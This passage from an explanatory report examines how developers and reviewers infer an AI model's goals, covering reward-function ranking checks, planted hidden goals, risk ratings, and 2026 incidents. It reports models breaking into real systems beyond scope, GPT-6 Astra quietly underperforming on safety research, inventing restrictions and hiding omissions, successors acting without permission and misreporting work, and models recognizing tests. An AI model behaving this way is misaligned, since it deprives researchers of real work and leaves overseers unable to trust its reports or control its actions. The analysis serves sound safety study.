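The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four options make six pairs, and the instructor's ranking differs from the reward function's on only one pair, the risky drive and staying parked. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. If the developer lowers the value of a crash to −90, the risky drive is worth 0 and ties with staying parked, which raises the coefficient to 0.91. At −100, the risky drive is worth −1 and the coefficient is 1.

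The developer might then conclude from the perfect coefficient that the reward function is right, but the coefficient covers only the four options the instructor ranked, so it does not guarantee a safe car. Under the new function, a drive with a 1% chance of a crash is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, far more than staying parked. If the instructor would refuse that risk too, the function would have to value a crash at less than −990 to match the instructor's preference.

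The coefficient can reveal differences that a test of the system's best behavior would miss. For example, crash values of −50 and −100 both rank a safe trip highest, so a fully trained car that could always complete its trip safely would act the same under either. A car that is still learning often has only imperfect options, and the two values can lead it to choose differently among them.

In the paper's experiment, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose among reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, aiming to match an expert's preferences. When they could see the coefficient as well as the functions, they were 41% more successful at choosing functions that trained a well-performing agent. They also found the work 1.5 times less mentally demanding, and 82% preferred having the coefficient. The improvement was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because so few people took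 part.

The experiment also gives some evidence that specialists judge a reward function less well when they only read it. The practitioners could see the whole function in both conditions, but they chose better when they could also compare its rankings with the expert's. This fits Mechergui and Sreedharan's proof that a supervisor can read a faulty reward function and approve it. However, the method assumes that the expert ranks consistently, and an expert who misunderstands the task would lead the developer to the wrong function.

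### Finding a goal that someone planted

Developers who train a language model with a reward model can compare the reward model's scores with people's rankings. But even if the two match, the language model may learn to pursue something else. To test how well developers judge a model's goals, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. One team can train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another team can then try to find it. The result depends heavily on what the second team can see. A team that can search the training data may find the goal written there, while a team that can only talk to the model is in much the same position as a user.

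A method that finds planted goals may not work as well on goals that nobody planted. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a harmful hidden goal. They examine it with a method that finds 90% of planted goals and never raises a false alarm, and they find nothing. If the method works equally well on unplanned goals, the probability falls to about 1%. If it finds only 30% of those, the probability falls only to about 7%.

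The rate may be lower for unplanned goals, because someone had to think of a planted goal and train the model to pursue it, and the investigators usually know that there is something to find. For example, the detection method that Wen and colleagues tried worked far better on a deliberately sabotaged model than on one trained in a more ordinary way. But a team that plants a goal can also train the model to conceal it, which could make it harder to find than a goal that arose by accident.

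Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

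Several pieces of moderately reassuring evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognizes when it is being tested could pass the current tests, and if earlier models could do this too, experience with them would also be less reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

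### What a risk rating implies about goals

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. In its review of the later report, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how reliably the company's alignment assessment would detect a problem.

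By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, points out that Anthropic had also found an eleven-month gap in a classifier it used to guard against chemical and biological misuse. The gap involved a safeguard rather than a model's goals, but it shows that a developer can be wrong for a long time about a system it controls.

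*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the new rating. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

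A developer and a reviewer can agree about how risky a model is but disagree about its goals. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has dangerous goals and a 10% chance that a model with such goals could cause a catastrophe. The reviewer puts these chances at 10% and 1%, so both estimate the overall risk at 0.1%. If a more capable model with dangerous goals would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer's estimate rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 5%. A risk estimate that turns out to be right is therefore weak evidence that the developer understood the model's goals.

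METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

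More access may not settle such disagreements, because the methods are immature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved a model's goals or only taught it to do well on the tests.

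### Mistakes about the situation and mistakes about the goal

Several incidents in 2026 forced developers to say what a model's behavior implied about its goals. In four cases, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believed what it was told would have thought it was attacking practice targets.

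As with the doctor, a model can do harm because it has a false belief about its situation or because it has different priorities. Anthropic at first favored the first, more reassuring explanation. According to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but whether their goals were also at fault depends on whether they saw signs that the systems were real and carried on anyway.

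The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, so the error cannot explain what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) and that its actions affected real people and organizations. The tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often customers would see the same behavior. It is more relevant to the model's own tendencies, which safeguards can mask.

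Anthropic's search for similar cases shows that a developer can have a record of an incident without knowing about it. Anthropic had found three of the four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff realized that the scan had missed a set in which the model had internet access. That set included the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. This search provides much stronger evidence than the first, but no team could read that many transcripts, so the developer's judgment now depends partly on how well its models assess each other's behavior.

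### A model that quietly did less work

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it called the model the most intelligent and aligned in the world, according to the news outlet Transformer. One piece of evidence came from a test based on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorized scope. OpenAI reported that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra.

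In another test, however, AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected Astra, the newer model, to stay within its limits more reliably in AISI's test too.

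A company's public claims are an imperfect measure of what its developers believe. OpenAI's staff, for example, were less certain than its slogan suggested. According to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said at the launch that understanding models gets harder as they become more capable, and that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment. In the document published with Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it deliberately underperformed in secret. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told people he was very worried that Astra was doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

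The worry was justified, at least about the behavior. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November 4 findings, dates the first signs to August 20, two weeks before the launch. Researchers at OpenAI had noticed that Astra added unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project evaluating whether models sabotage their tasks made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of these sessions as misaligned.

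To check the staff's impression, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

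OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what accounted for the gap:

| Runs included | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Stated decisions to withhold help account for little of the gap, so looking only for them would miss most of the problem. Ethical doubt seems much more important, but the smaller gap in the last row shows only that doubt and poor work went together, not that one caused the other. Doubts were probably most common on the most sensitive tasks, so removing the runs with doubts also changed which tasks remained.

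The pattern also appeared in real use. In 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks that employees gave Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help without telling the user. Given the experiment, the true rate of underperformance may well be higher. In one case, a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

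### What OpenAI could and could not explain

OpenAI replied that Astra was probably too cautious. Adding an instruction to be careful increased the gap by half, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research. OpenAI could not rule out motives that did not appear in the model's reasoning. One OpenAI employee, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggested that the model was simply uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to misbehave. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help.

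Nanda's point holds whatever the motive was. OpenAI distinguishes between refusing openly, which a model may do for safety reasons, and letting a researcher think the work is finished. If Astra was overcautious, it shared the researcher's concern about harm but gave it more weight. If it had refused openly, the researcher could have discussed the refusal, rewritten the request or used another model. Silently leaving out work could instead lead the researcher to conclude that a safety method does not work.

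OpenAI had far better evidence than any user when it looked for the cause. It could see that the gap grew from almost zero to 6 points during reinforcement learning. It found that one automatic grader used in training rated quiet underperformance more favorably than either open refusal or full help. It also identified a set of training examples that made a model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. When OpenAI subtracted the changes these examples made to the model's weights, the gap disappeared.

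Even so, OpenAI could not establish which of these had caused the problem, despite having access to the whole training process. Further experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain it, and subtracting their effect is not part of normal training. Developers could, however, test explanations that users could only guess at.

In September, a user named Keltan, who works at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had already complained that Astra made subtle mistakes in videos about AI risk but not in work for a youth arts charity. Claude did the MIRI work without such trouble. These comparisons are informal, and Keltan admitted to disliking OpenAI, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But like OpenAI's matched tasks, they compare one kind of work with another and one model with another. Most users never make such comparisons, which may be one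 reason so few people noticed hidden goals in the earlier experiments.

### When developers catch the problem first

Developers sometimes judge a model accurately before the public sees it. In 2025, OpenAI let Anthropic test several of its models. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did well in a range of difficult scenarios, as OpenAI's own tests had suggested they would. Agreement between two companies is better evidence than one company's assessment, although their tests may miss the same problems.

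OpenAI also caught problems in Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did not quite meet the company's standard, and OpenAI shelved it. Its developers had found behavior that conflicted with users' wishes, which users might have discovered only after the model had acted on their behalf.

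In the same tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up too easily but would also stop at the limits of its authority. Jain said that this balance remains hard to strike. As with the developer who made a car give more weight to speed, a change that fixes one fault can create another. But OpenAI had not established what made the new version worse, and said it would investigate.

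The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the public. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Similar scores are therefore weaker evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra than about GPT-6 Astra, because a model that recognizes more tests has more opportunity to behave differently outside them.
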